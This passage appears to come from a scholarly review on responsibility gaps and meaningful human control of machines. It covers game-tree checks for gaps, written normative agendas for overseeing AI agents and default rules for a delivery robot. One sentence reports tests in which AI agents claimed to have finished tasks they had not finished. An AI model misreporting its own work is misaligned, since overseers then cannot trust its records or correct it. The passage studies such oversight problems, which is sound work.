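Gaps can return when there are three agents. In December 2014, legislators introduced a bill to let the Governor grant clemency without the board's support. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused to support clemency, nobody would have been responsible in either sense. The board could no longer guarantee from the start that Beach would stay in prison, since the legislature might have passed the bill. The state's House of Representatives did approve it, and the Governor granted clemency in November 2015. The collision in the right aisle is also a gap in both senses, because no agent could guarantee a collision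 from the start.

### Being responsible for a gap

In Shi's three-agent case, the legislature could have avoided the gap by passing the bill. It is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Shi calls *higher-order responsibility*. Agents can also be responsible for somebody else's responsibility. If the board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses it, the Governor is responsible for Beach staying in prison, and the board is responsible for the Governor's responsibility, because it could have refused first. Shi suggests that this concept helps when the agent who acted is not a proper subject of blame, such as a child with a guardian or an autonomous machine with a designer.

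In the warehouse, the supervisor has second-order responsibility for the collision in the right aisle. Clearing that aisle would have ensured that somebody was responsible for any collision, even if it did not prevent one.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) extends the idea to any number of levels. In one example, factories A, B and C each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. The factories decide in that order whether to dump it, and each knows what the earlier ones did.

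- If only C dumps, C has first-order responsibility, because it could have saved the fish.
- If B dumps after A has refrained, B has second-order responsibility. By refraining, B would have ensured that C was responsible if the fish died.
- If A dumps, A has third-order responsibility. By refraining, A would have ensured that B or C was responsible, at first or second order, if the fish died.

A design has a gap of order d if some harmful outcome leaves nobody responsible at any order up to d. Jiang and Naumov prove that there is never a gap of order d when at most d agents each act once in a fixed sequence, provided that the harm was avoidable. Shi had already proved that gaps disappear at a high enough order, even in trees where agents act repeatedly, but for ten agents with two options each, Shi's bound on that order was 1,023, compared with 10 for Jiang and Naumov.

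However, the order of responsibility is a poor guide to blame. If A dumps its 20 kg and the others dump nothing, A alone kills the fish, but its responsibility is only third-order because B or C might have killed them anyway. The NESS test from the section on causal models would identify A's dumping as a cause.

The guarantee also depends on counting machines as agents who can be responsible. If only people count, and a machine acts last and can cause harm whatever people have done, the gap remains at every order. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for a machine's actions should for now probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. The tree would then need a branching point for them. But if the manufacturer first decides whether to release the machine, the manufacturer is responsible for every accident, because it could have guaranteed safety by not releasing it. Every design would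 then pass the check, however bad. The check is therefore informative only if the tree starts after the decision to use the machine.

### Dictators and shared responsibility

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) identifies exactly which designs have no gaps when there are two possible results and everybody knows the earlier moves. They are the "elected dictatorships", in which every path passes through a point where one agent can settle the result either way. The robot that announces its aisle first in effect gives this power to either the supervisor or the operator.

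This theorem requires somebody to be responsible for good results too. In Naumov and Tao's example, launching a nuclear missile requires an order from the President and two officers turning their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, since any of them could have prevented it. But if an officer refuses, nobody is responsible for the missile staying in its silo, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

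Safety engineers usually need someone to be responsible for harmful outcomes, not for every outcome, so they can avoid gaps without a dictator. For instance, they could give two people separate stop buttons, either of which stops the machine.

Both people would then be responsible for an accident that neither prevented. Computer scientists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that if agents act in turn and see all earlier moves, only elected dictatorships can avoid it. With two agents, one must be a dictator from the start.

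The order of moves can close responsibility gaps, but it can also create diffusion, where more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, the dancers Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified unless a woman and a man on their team wear the same colour. If they choose at the same time, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a disqualification. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible. If she chooses last, only she is responsible.

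These researchers generally treat diffusion as undesirable because it lets people blame each other or wait for someone else to act. Those are real problems, but removing one of two stop buttons to make blame clearer would probably cause more accidents. Tracing requires at least one suitable person, so a design with two also meets the requirement.

### How hard the check is

If an engineer has the complete tree, the check is quick. Shi proves that the checking time is at most proportional to the number of points in the tree multiplied by the length of the formula. But the tree grows rapidly with each added decision. Twenty yes-or-no decisions give about a million outcomes, and sixty give more than a billion billion.

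A logical formula can describe a large tree compactly, but checking it is then much harder. To establish that there is no gap, a computer has to answer a question with three layers:

*For every* harmful combination of actions, *is there* an agent with an action that, *for every* later choice by the others, avoids the harm?

The *polynomial hierarchy* classifies problems by the number of such layers. Asking a solver whether some input makes a program fail has one layer ("is there"), so it is at the first level. Checking for ordinary gaps is at the third. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps of order d is complete for Π₂d₊₁, the class at level 2d + 1 whose questions begin with "for every". Each further order adds an "is there" and a "for every", so second-order gaps are at level 5 and third-order gaps at level 7.

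"Complete" means that the problem belongs to that level and is at least as hard as any other problem there. Most complexity theorists believe that every level is harder than the one below. If so, no algorithm can check every design quickly, although many designs may still be easy to check.

Checking a design for diffusion is at level 2. Checking that it has neither gaps nor diffusion is also at level 2, so it is, surprisingly, easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone.

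### Requirements that extend over time

Each agent in Jiang and Naumov's model acts once, but a robot acts many times, and its requirements may concern the whole run, such as "never enter an aisle until somebody has cleared it". *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses a temporal logic for runs that end, with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". It models one agent and treats everything else as that agent's environment.

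They distinguish *attributing* responsibility after a run from *anticipating* it beforehand, and they define three forms:

- Passive: the harm happened, but a different strategy would have avoided it, given how the environment behaved.
- Inexcusable passive: in addition, that other strategy would have done at least as well however the environment behaved.
- Active: the agent's strategy guaranteed the harm, which was not inevitable.

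Suppose a robot must ensure that a plant gets water exactly once in a day. It waters the plant in the morning, and it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible, since doing nothing would have worked. But doing nothing would have failed on a dry day, so the robot has an excuse.

An agent anticipates a form of responsibility if the environment could behave in a way that would make the agent responsible. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can always avoid anticipating inexcusable responsibility. To do so, it has to choose a *best-effort* strategy, one for which no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Such a strategy always exists, so a designer can look for one before release.

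Attribution is harder because it depends on what the other agents would have done. If the warehouse robot would have turned right regardless, the supervisor is passively responsible for the collision there, although not counterfactually responsible in Shi's sense. If clearing the right aisle would have made the robot turn left, where the operator would have done nothing, the supervisor is not even passively responsible. The robot's log records only that it turned right. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) acknowledges that knowing everyone's strategy is "a very strong demand", particularly when some of the agents are human.

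De Giacomo and colleagues therefore also define a version that needs only the log. It holds agents responsible if they would be responsible under at least one behaviour of the environment that fits the log. Meeting this condition is a sensible reason to investigate the supervisor, but a verdict based on it alone would be harsh.

The table shows how the difficulty grows with each part of the input. The results are the same for anticipation and for attribution from a log.

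| Form of responsibility | Length of the requirement | Length of the environment's description | Size of the agent's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Inexcusable passive | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Active | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |

PSPACE problems, like the earlier check of counterfactuals, can take very long to solve. For 2EXPTIME problems, adding one symbol to the description of the environment can roughly square the running time. A larger strategy or a longer log increases the time only moderately. An engineer who wants a usable check should therefore keep the description of the environment short.

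### What an engineer learns

The answer is yes or no, and a "no" can come with a counterexample, a run that ends in harm with nobody responsible. In the warehouse, the counterexample is "the supervisor does not clear the right aisle and the robot goes right". This is specific enough for a manager to change the procedure before anyone gets hurt. The check suits procedures for approvals, handovers and emergency stops, which involve few people with few options. De Giacomo and colleagues describe their work as theoretical but say existing techniques could implement it. Jiang and Naumov leave the design of gap-free procedures to future research.

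A "yes" is less useful, because the easiest way to get one is to give an operator a stop button that works until the last moment. The operator then counts as responsible for every accident, even with only half a second to react, because the tree does not represent time pressure or attention. A design can therefore pass the check by creating what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest a system absorbs the blame for failures of the wider organisation.

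The check also identifies who could have prevented a harm, even if someone else should have. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits the car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the car's driver is responsible in their model. If the tree began earlier, with the lorry driver deciding how closely to follow, the lorry driver would be responsible too.

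Designers can rarely guarantee that a real machine is safe, because sensors and brakes sometimes fail. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) allows for chance and gives each agent a degree of responsibility. It calculates this degree with the Shapley value, which averages how much an agent adds to each possible group of other agents.

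### Preventing harm and understanding the machine

A basic game tree represents neither the human comprehension nor the acceptance that *Human-controllable AI* (2025) considers necessary for meaningful human control.

The check and the tracing condition can give different results. In the earlier case of the programmers and the commanders, the commanders could have chosen not to use the flawed weapon, so they are counterfactually responsible for the harm it does and the check finds no gap, even though nobody satisfied the tracing condition. Conversely, the warehouse supervisor may satisfy the tracing condition by understanding the robot perfectly and expecting to answer for it, but the collision in the right aisle is still a gap in the tree.

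Some models include part of what people know. In the paper on gaps, Naumov and Tao discuss drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks the wrong one. He had a winning move but didn't know which it was, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible. They therefore count an agent as responsible only if the agent *knew* a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. If a faulty display hid the robot's announcement from both people in the warehouse, neither would know how to guarantee safety, and every collision would again leave a responsibility gap.

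Under this requirement, electing a dictator who knows how to bring about either result is enough to avoid gaps but no longer necessary. Every gap-free design still needs someone on each path who can settle the result either way and knows how to bring about at least one of the two results.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, also allow for imperfect information. They distinguish strategic responsibility, which accounts for what agents knew, from causal responsibility, which includes agents who caused the outcome unknowingly.

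| Work | Can agents be unaware of earlier moves? |
|---|---|
| Shi | No, left to future work |
| Naumov and Tao on diffusion | No |
| Jiang and Naumov on gaps and diffusion | No |
| Jiang and Naumov on higher-order responsibility | No |
| Naumov and Tao on gaps | Yes |
| Baier and colleagues | Yes |
| De Giacomo and colleagues | No, but the agent does not know the environment's strategy |

Not knowing what the robot can do is different from not knowing which move it has made. An engineer can represent the first kind of ignorance by adding a hidden first move that determines whether the robot has a certain flaw, and treating the two cases as indistinguishable to the operator. The check would then cover part of clause (a) of the tracing condition, at least for flaws the engineer has thought of. None of these trees represents clause (b), because they show what people can do and sometimes what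 they know about earlier moves, but not whether they realise they will have to answer for the result.

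## Whether human reasons must be specified for the machine

To check a game tree for responsibility gaps, an engineer needs a list of the outcomes that count as harm, but nobody has to give that list to the robot in the tree. The tracking condition requires a machine's behaviour to change with human moral reasons, which raises the harder question of whether someone has to write those reasons down in a form the machine can use.

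*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for machines to learn moral reasons from criticism. Its example is a robot that carries parcels across a river on a narrow bridge. If somebody is standing on the bridge, the robot should wait, because it may push them into the water as it passes. If somebody has fallen in, it should stop delivering and pull them out.

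### Why someone has to write them down

A tester cannot show that the robot responds to the relevant reasons without knowing what those reasons are. Suppose the robot stops in front of the bridge when a person is on it, and also when a swan is. Whether the stop for the swan is a fault depends on whether the swan's safety is a relevant reason, and watching the robot for longer won't settle that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this point and write that designers must first identify the relevant people, the relevant reasons, and how responsive the system should be in each setting.

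Another argument for specifying reasons is based on how people delegate work. A manager can leave much unsaid because employees learn it through training and from colleagues, and the manager can check in conversation whether they have understood. In their paper on human oversight, Baum and colleagues argue that none of this is reliably available with AI agents that work for long periods with little supervision, so people have to state their plans, values and commitments in advance. The argument is stronger for reasons specific to one situation than for general ones. A language model's training data includes a great deal about what couriers owe their customers, but not what this courier company promised one customer last week.

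### Why the machine may not need them

Tracking is a relation between behaviour and reasons, and it can hold whatever produces the behaviour. A robot that learned by imitating human couriers might wait for people on the bridge although nobody wrote a rule telling it to. A remote operator could watch the bridge and stop the robot, so that the operator recognises the reason and the robot only responds to a signal. The city could also build a second bridge for robots so that they never meet pedestrians, like the separate lanes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for some cars.

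The robot on the second bridge seems to fail the counterfactual test on its own. It would push off anyone who climbed onto the bridge, so its behaviour does not depend on whether a person is there. But Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a "system" in this debate also includes the people, laws and infrastructure around the machine. Here the city responds to pedestrians' safety, since it built the bridge to protect them and would presumably put up a fence if they started using it. If nobody at the city would notice or care if people used the bridge, the system does not track their safety, even though the bridge may keep them safe for now.

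An environment can also keep a machine's behavior in line with human reasons that nobody listed. A fence that keeps pedestrians off the robots' bridge also keeps off dogs and children chasing a ball. Similarly, an AI secretary with no access to a folder of unpublished manuscripts cannot leak them, whether or not the AI represents confidentiality internally.

These methods are not enough when a reason can change without changing anything the machine or its operator observes. Someone then has to communicate the reason. For example, if one parcel contains insulin that a patient needs within the hour, the robot cannot treat it differently unless somebody tells the robot or its operator that the parcel is urgent. An "urgent" label is enough, and the robot need not know why.

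### What the machine represents and what the evaluator specifies

The arguments on one side are mostly about representing reasons, and those on the other are mostly about specifying them. A machine *represents* a reason if something inside it, such as a rule or a score, stands for that reason. An evaluator *specifies* a reason by stating when it is present and what behaviour it calls for. The evaluator needs to specify that the robot should not push anyone into the water, whether the robot follows a rule, imitates couriers, obeys an operator or has its own bridge. Only the rule-following robot has to represent that reason.

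Kozlovski seems to require more, since on his account a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Applying this requirement to the software itself would exclude the second bridge, but applying it to the wider system would allow people to identify and weigh the reasons.

An evaluator doesn't need a complete moral theory either. Judgements about particular cases can be enough if they come with reasons. If the evaluator says only that the robot was right to stop, a tester can't tell whether to remove the person, the rain or the swan to see if the robot then moves. If the evaluator says it was right to stop because someone was on the bridge, the tester knows to remove the person.

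### Facts and states of mind

An evaluator also has to decide whether to specify normative or motivating reasons. Suppose a customer marks a parcel "urgent", believing it contains insulin, but it contains socks. The customer's belief and concern for the patient are a motivating reason to hurry, but there is no normative reason, because no fact counts in favour of hurrying.

In 2022 the philosopher Veluwenkamp argued that tracking must concern normative reasons. Writers on meaningful human control often count intentions, plans and goals as reasons, but people can intend or plan things they have no good reason to do. The tracking condition also comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which excuses people who cannot respond to good reasons. For example, a drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason but cannot act on the fact that stopping would make life better.

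On this reading, a weapon that a commander knowingly uses for an unlawful attack fails the tracking condition, contrary to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold. Fischer and Ravizza's account can still explain why the commander is to blame. It requires only the ability to respond to good reasons, and the commander could have decided not to launch. The commander and the weapon together therefore had that ability, although the weapon alone did not.

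Kozlovski objects that machines should sometimes follow bad motivating reasons. In one example, a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will gamble away a child's college fund. Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse, although it should certainly refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. Veluwenkamp could reply that an adult's right to choose a destination is itself a normative reason. That seems correct, but it means that the evaluator must specify where people's wishes count. Kozlovski suggests doing this with the moral operational design domain, which could keep the car on the road while leaving out the passenger's purpose.

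### Whose reasons they are

Some reasons belong to particular people. If a patient is my mother, I have an *agent-relative* reason to bring her insulin, because the reason depends on her relation to me. If a patient will die without insulin, anyone who can help has an *agent-neutral* reason to bring it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use tracking to identify who controls a machine by asking whose reasons it follows. Veluwenkamp argues that this commits them to agent-relative reasons. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the danger of drowning is as much a reason for the robot's designer as for its operator or a passer-by. A robot that waits at the bridge then tracks everyone's reasons equally, so we cannot tell from its behaviour who is in control or who should answer for it.

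Veluwenkamp describes three possible solutions. The first is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting many respected moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then Fischer and Ravizza's theory no longer supports the condition. The third is to leave the assignment of responsibility to tracing alone. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, and it requires giving up the least, because the formulas for tracing already identify a person by what they knew and could have done, regardless of whose reasons the machine followed.

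Baum and colleagues try to preserve a role for tracking. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary answers messages and arranges meetings. She must follow norms of confidentiality as a member of her institution and norms of mentorship as a supervisor. Even if these norms ultimately rest on agent-neutral reasons, they apply to the secretary through her roles, so the secretary tracks *her* reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this works only where somebody has such a role.

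But everything here seems to depend on the roles. If a deputy is bound by the same confidentiality rule, the secretary's discretion fits the deputy's reasons just as well. To find out who must answer for the secretary, one would have to look up who deployed it, which is a question for tracing.

### When the reasons do not settle the choice

Even an evaluator who knows every relevant reason may be unable to say which action is best. Kozlovski uses the term *underdetermination* for cases where the reasons neither make one option better nor make the options equally good. In an example he takes from Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. Options can sometimes be compared without a common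 unit. Nobody can measure justice in units, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

Underdetermination is a problem for tracking because the conditionals pair each reason with one behaviour it calls for. Kozlovski describes an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer might negotiate with them or punish them, and Kozlovski thinks no calculation could identify a single best response. Assigning a precise weight to each reason would produce an answer that the reasons themselves do not determine.

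He also directs this objection at the proximity scale, assuming it gives each reason a numerical value. This is partly unfair, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio only put reasons in order. However, that order would not settle the officer's decision either.

The tracking condition is fairly easy to adapt. For each situation s, let P(s) be the set of options that the reasons permit. The system tracks the reasons if its behaviour is in P(s) in every relevant situation. It must change its behaviour when a new reason rules out what it was going to do, but may choose freely among the remaining options.

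Checking single decisions in this way can miss a bad pattern. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the AI secretary has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. Those reasons don't justify the whole series of refusals, so an evaluator also has to specify what is acceptable over time.

Kozlovski mentions two ways of choosing when reasons run out. One is to adopt one of several legitimate, more precise definitions of what makes an option better. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. Kozlovski leaves it to future research to apply either method to meaningful human control. If Chang is right, commitments are a clear case in which people have to tell the machine something. Until the officer commits to reconciliation,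 a program that advises the officer has no such reason to track. Once the officer has committed, the program cannot infer the commitment from the facts about the mutiny.

For tracing, the difficulty arises when people rely on a program's advice. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to patient A, although the reasons would also have permitted giving it to patient B. Kozlovski separates three questions about the doctor who follows the recommendation:

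- Is she to blame if something is wrong with the decision? Here it may be enough to know that the program did not use bad reasons.
- Can she justify the decision? "A is younger" does not explain why age outweighed everything in B's favour.
- Does the decision express her own values? It is hard to say so if she doesn't know which value judgements the program relied on.

A program could refuse to make recommendations in such cases, but it would be of little use if the cases were common. If it does make recommendations, Kozlovski says, the doctor needs detailed information about the trade-offs that the designers built into it.

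The original tracing condition is less demanding than this. It requires someone to understand what the program can do and that they are answerable for it, not to show that A was the better choice. A doctor who knows and accepts the hospital's rule for such cases can truthfully say that either choice was defensible and that the rule favoured A.

### A written agenda for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues turn several of these ideas into a method for overseeing AI agents. Before the agent starts, the person delegating the work writes a *normative agenda*. It contains the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should consider, and when it must ask a human. The agenda need not be complete. After the agent has worked for a while, the person reads the record, looks for reasons that were left out, and revises the agenda. The head of the research group might discover this way how much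 she cares about seeing students.

Following Veluwenkamp, they want the agenda to contain mainly normative reasons. They also think that no closed list of rules can capture how these reasons interact. For instance, the secretary may decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not from one who turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Their working assumption is Jonathan Dancy's view that the same fact can favour an action in one case and count against it in another. A mechanism that reduces reasons to a closed list therefore fails their standard, even if the agent behaves correctly in every case.

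This is more than tracking requires. Baum and colleagues treat tracking as a separate demand on the agent's behaviour, and the form of the agenda matters because people have to inspect and revise it. The agenda also introduces a new way to fail, because an agent that follows it perfectly tracks the person's reasons only as far as that person has written them down correctly. Inspection can reveal a mismatch between the agenda and those reasons, but only if the records are reliable. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that if current technology cannot meet their standards, people should postpone using high-risk agents.

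Inspection also reveals cases that the agenda did not settle. According to Baum and colleagues, the person's reaction to such a case may show an unwritten priority or uncertainty about what the priority should be. Kozlovski's argument adds the possibility that there is no correct priority, in which case more inspection would not help and the person would have to make a commitment.

### Scores, sentences and default rules

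People who give a machine reasons can write them as numbers, ordinary sentences or rules with exceptions. These forms differ most when something unforeseen happens. Suppose the delivery robot's designers thought of people standing on the bridge but not of people in the water, and someone falls in.

The designers might score the robot's actions, giving it 10 points for a delivery and deducting 100 for pushing someone off the bridge. The person in the water does not affect the score, so the robot delivers the parcel and gets all 10 points. Reason scores for automated cars have the same limitation, because they cover only the parties and concerns that somebody chose beforehand.

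To fix this, the designers have to assign a numerical reward to a rescue. That number also determines what the robot does if it can reach the drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge. The robot waits if the reward is 50 points, but pushes the person off if it is 150. At exactly 100, a small bonus for fast delivery would decide the matter. In their 2024 paper, Baum and colleagues object that using such rewards assumes that the moral goodness of an action can be quantified, and that the rewards provide no explicit justification for what the robot does.

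The designers could instead control the robot with a language model and tell it, "Deliver the parcel, and don't push anyone off the bridge." The model may well help the person in the water, because it has learned from human writing that people rescue each other. So a reason that nobody listed can immediately affect its behaviour.

But the designers cannot be sure that it will, so they would have to test its decisions from the outside, as Suryana and colleagues do with driving models. The oversight paper by Baum and colleagues cites evidence that language models do well on neatly presented moral problems but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details in noisy situations. Someone drowning at the edge of a camera image is such a detail. Adding a sentence about people in the water to the prompt takes a minute, but the designers then have to repeat their tests, because the new sentence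 may change how the model acts on the rest of the prompt.

**Default rules.** The philosopher John Horty represents reasons as default rules, which apply unless something defeats them. Two are enough for the bridge:

- δ₁: if someone is on the bridge, wait;
- δ₂: if someone is in the water, rescue them.

The facts trigger a rule if they make its "if" part true. A triggered rule defeats another triggered rule of lower priority if the robot cannot do what both require. Horty calls a set of rules a *proper scenario* if it contains exactly those triggered rules that nothing in the set contradicts and no rule defeats. The robot considers only actions that fit a proper scenario.

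| Who is in danger | Can the robot both wait and rescue? | Priority | Proper scenarios | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the bridge | – | None needed | {δ₁} | Waits |
| Both people | Yes | None needed | {δ₁, δ₂} | Does both |
| Both people | No | None | {δ₁} or {δ₂} | Picks one at random |
| Both people | No | δ₂ above δ₁ | {δ₂} | Rescues |

If the designers included only δ₁, the person in the water triggers no rule, and the robot keeps delivering, just as it does with scores. A "moral judge", who can be an ordinary person, tells the robot afterwards that it should have rescued someone because they were drowning. The robot then adds δ₂ and ranks it above the rules it had been following. Unlike the repair with scores, this one doesn't require anyone to choose a number, and everyone can read what has changed. But because the correction comes after the failure, it may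 be too late to save the person in the water.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested a first version. It blocks movements that would push someone off the bridge and treats rescuing as a separate task that the robot has to learn. In simulations, the robot learned the reasons from feedback and acted on them. The feedback came from a program with fixed rules, so the tests do not show how well the robot would learn from people who contradict each other.

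The judge can teach the robot only about facts it already detects. The 2024 design assumes that the robot has labels such as "person in the water" and information about which movements belong to a rescue. Without the label, the judge's criticism has no effect. Default rules can therefore handle a fact that the robot detects but nobody had recognised as a reason, but not a fact that nobody had thought to make it detect.

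The method can also generalise too far from one case. Once δ₂ ranks above δ₁, the robot will push anyone off the bridge, even a child who cannot swim, to reach a person in the water. The judge could correct this by giving a more specific rule about such children. But if the judge says only that the robot should have waited because someone was on the bridge, the robot ranks each rule above the other and no longer has a usable order. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research.

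When no priority exists, default rules at least show that the robot's reasons do not settle the choice, whereas a score would select an option on any small difference. It may be permissible for the robot to choose at random, but then no person has made the choice. The designers could instead have the robot ask its operator and store the answer as a new priority.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE (2026)* divides a robot's decisions between two modules. A moral module uses default rules to determine which types of action are permissible, and another module chooses among them to achieve the robot's goal. An overseer or an expert committee can correct the moral module by naming the right type of action and the reason for it.

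A designer could add a language model that looks for facts no rule covers and alerts the operator when it finds one. The robot might then notice the person in the water the first time such a case arises. The designer would still have to decide what the robot should do until the operator answers.
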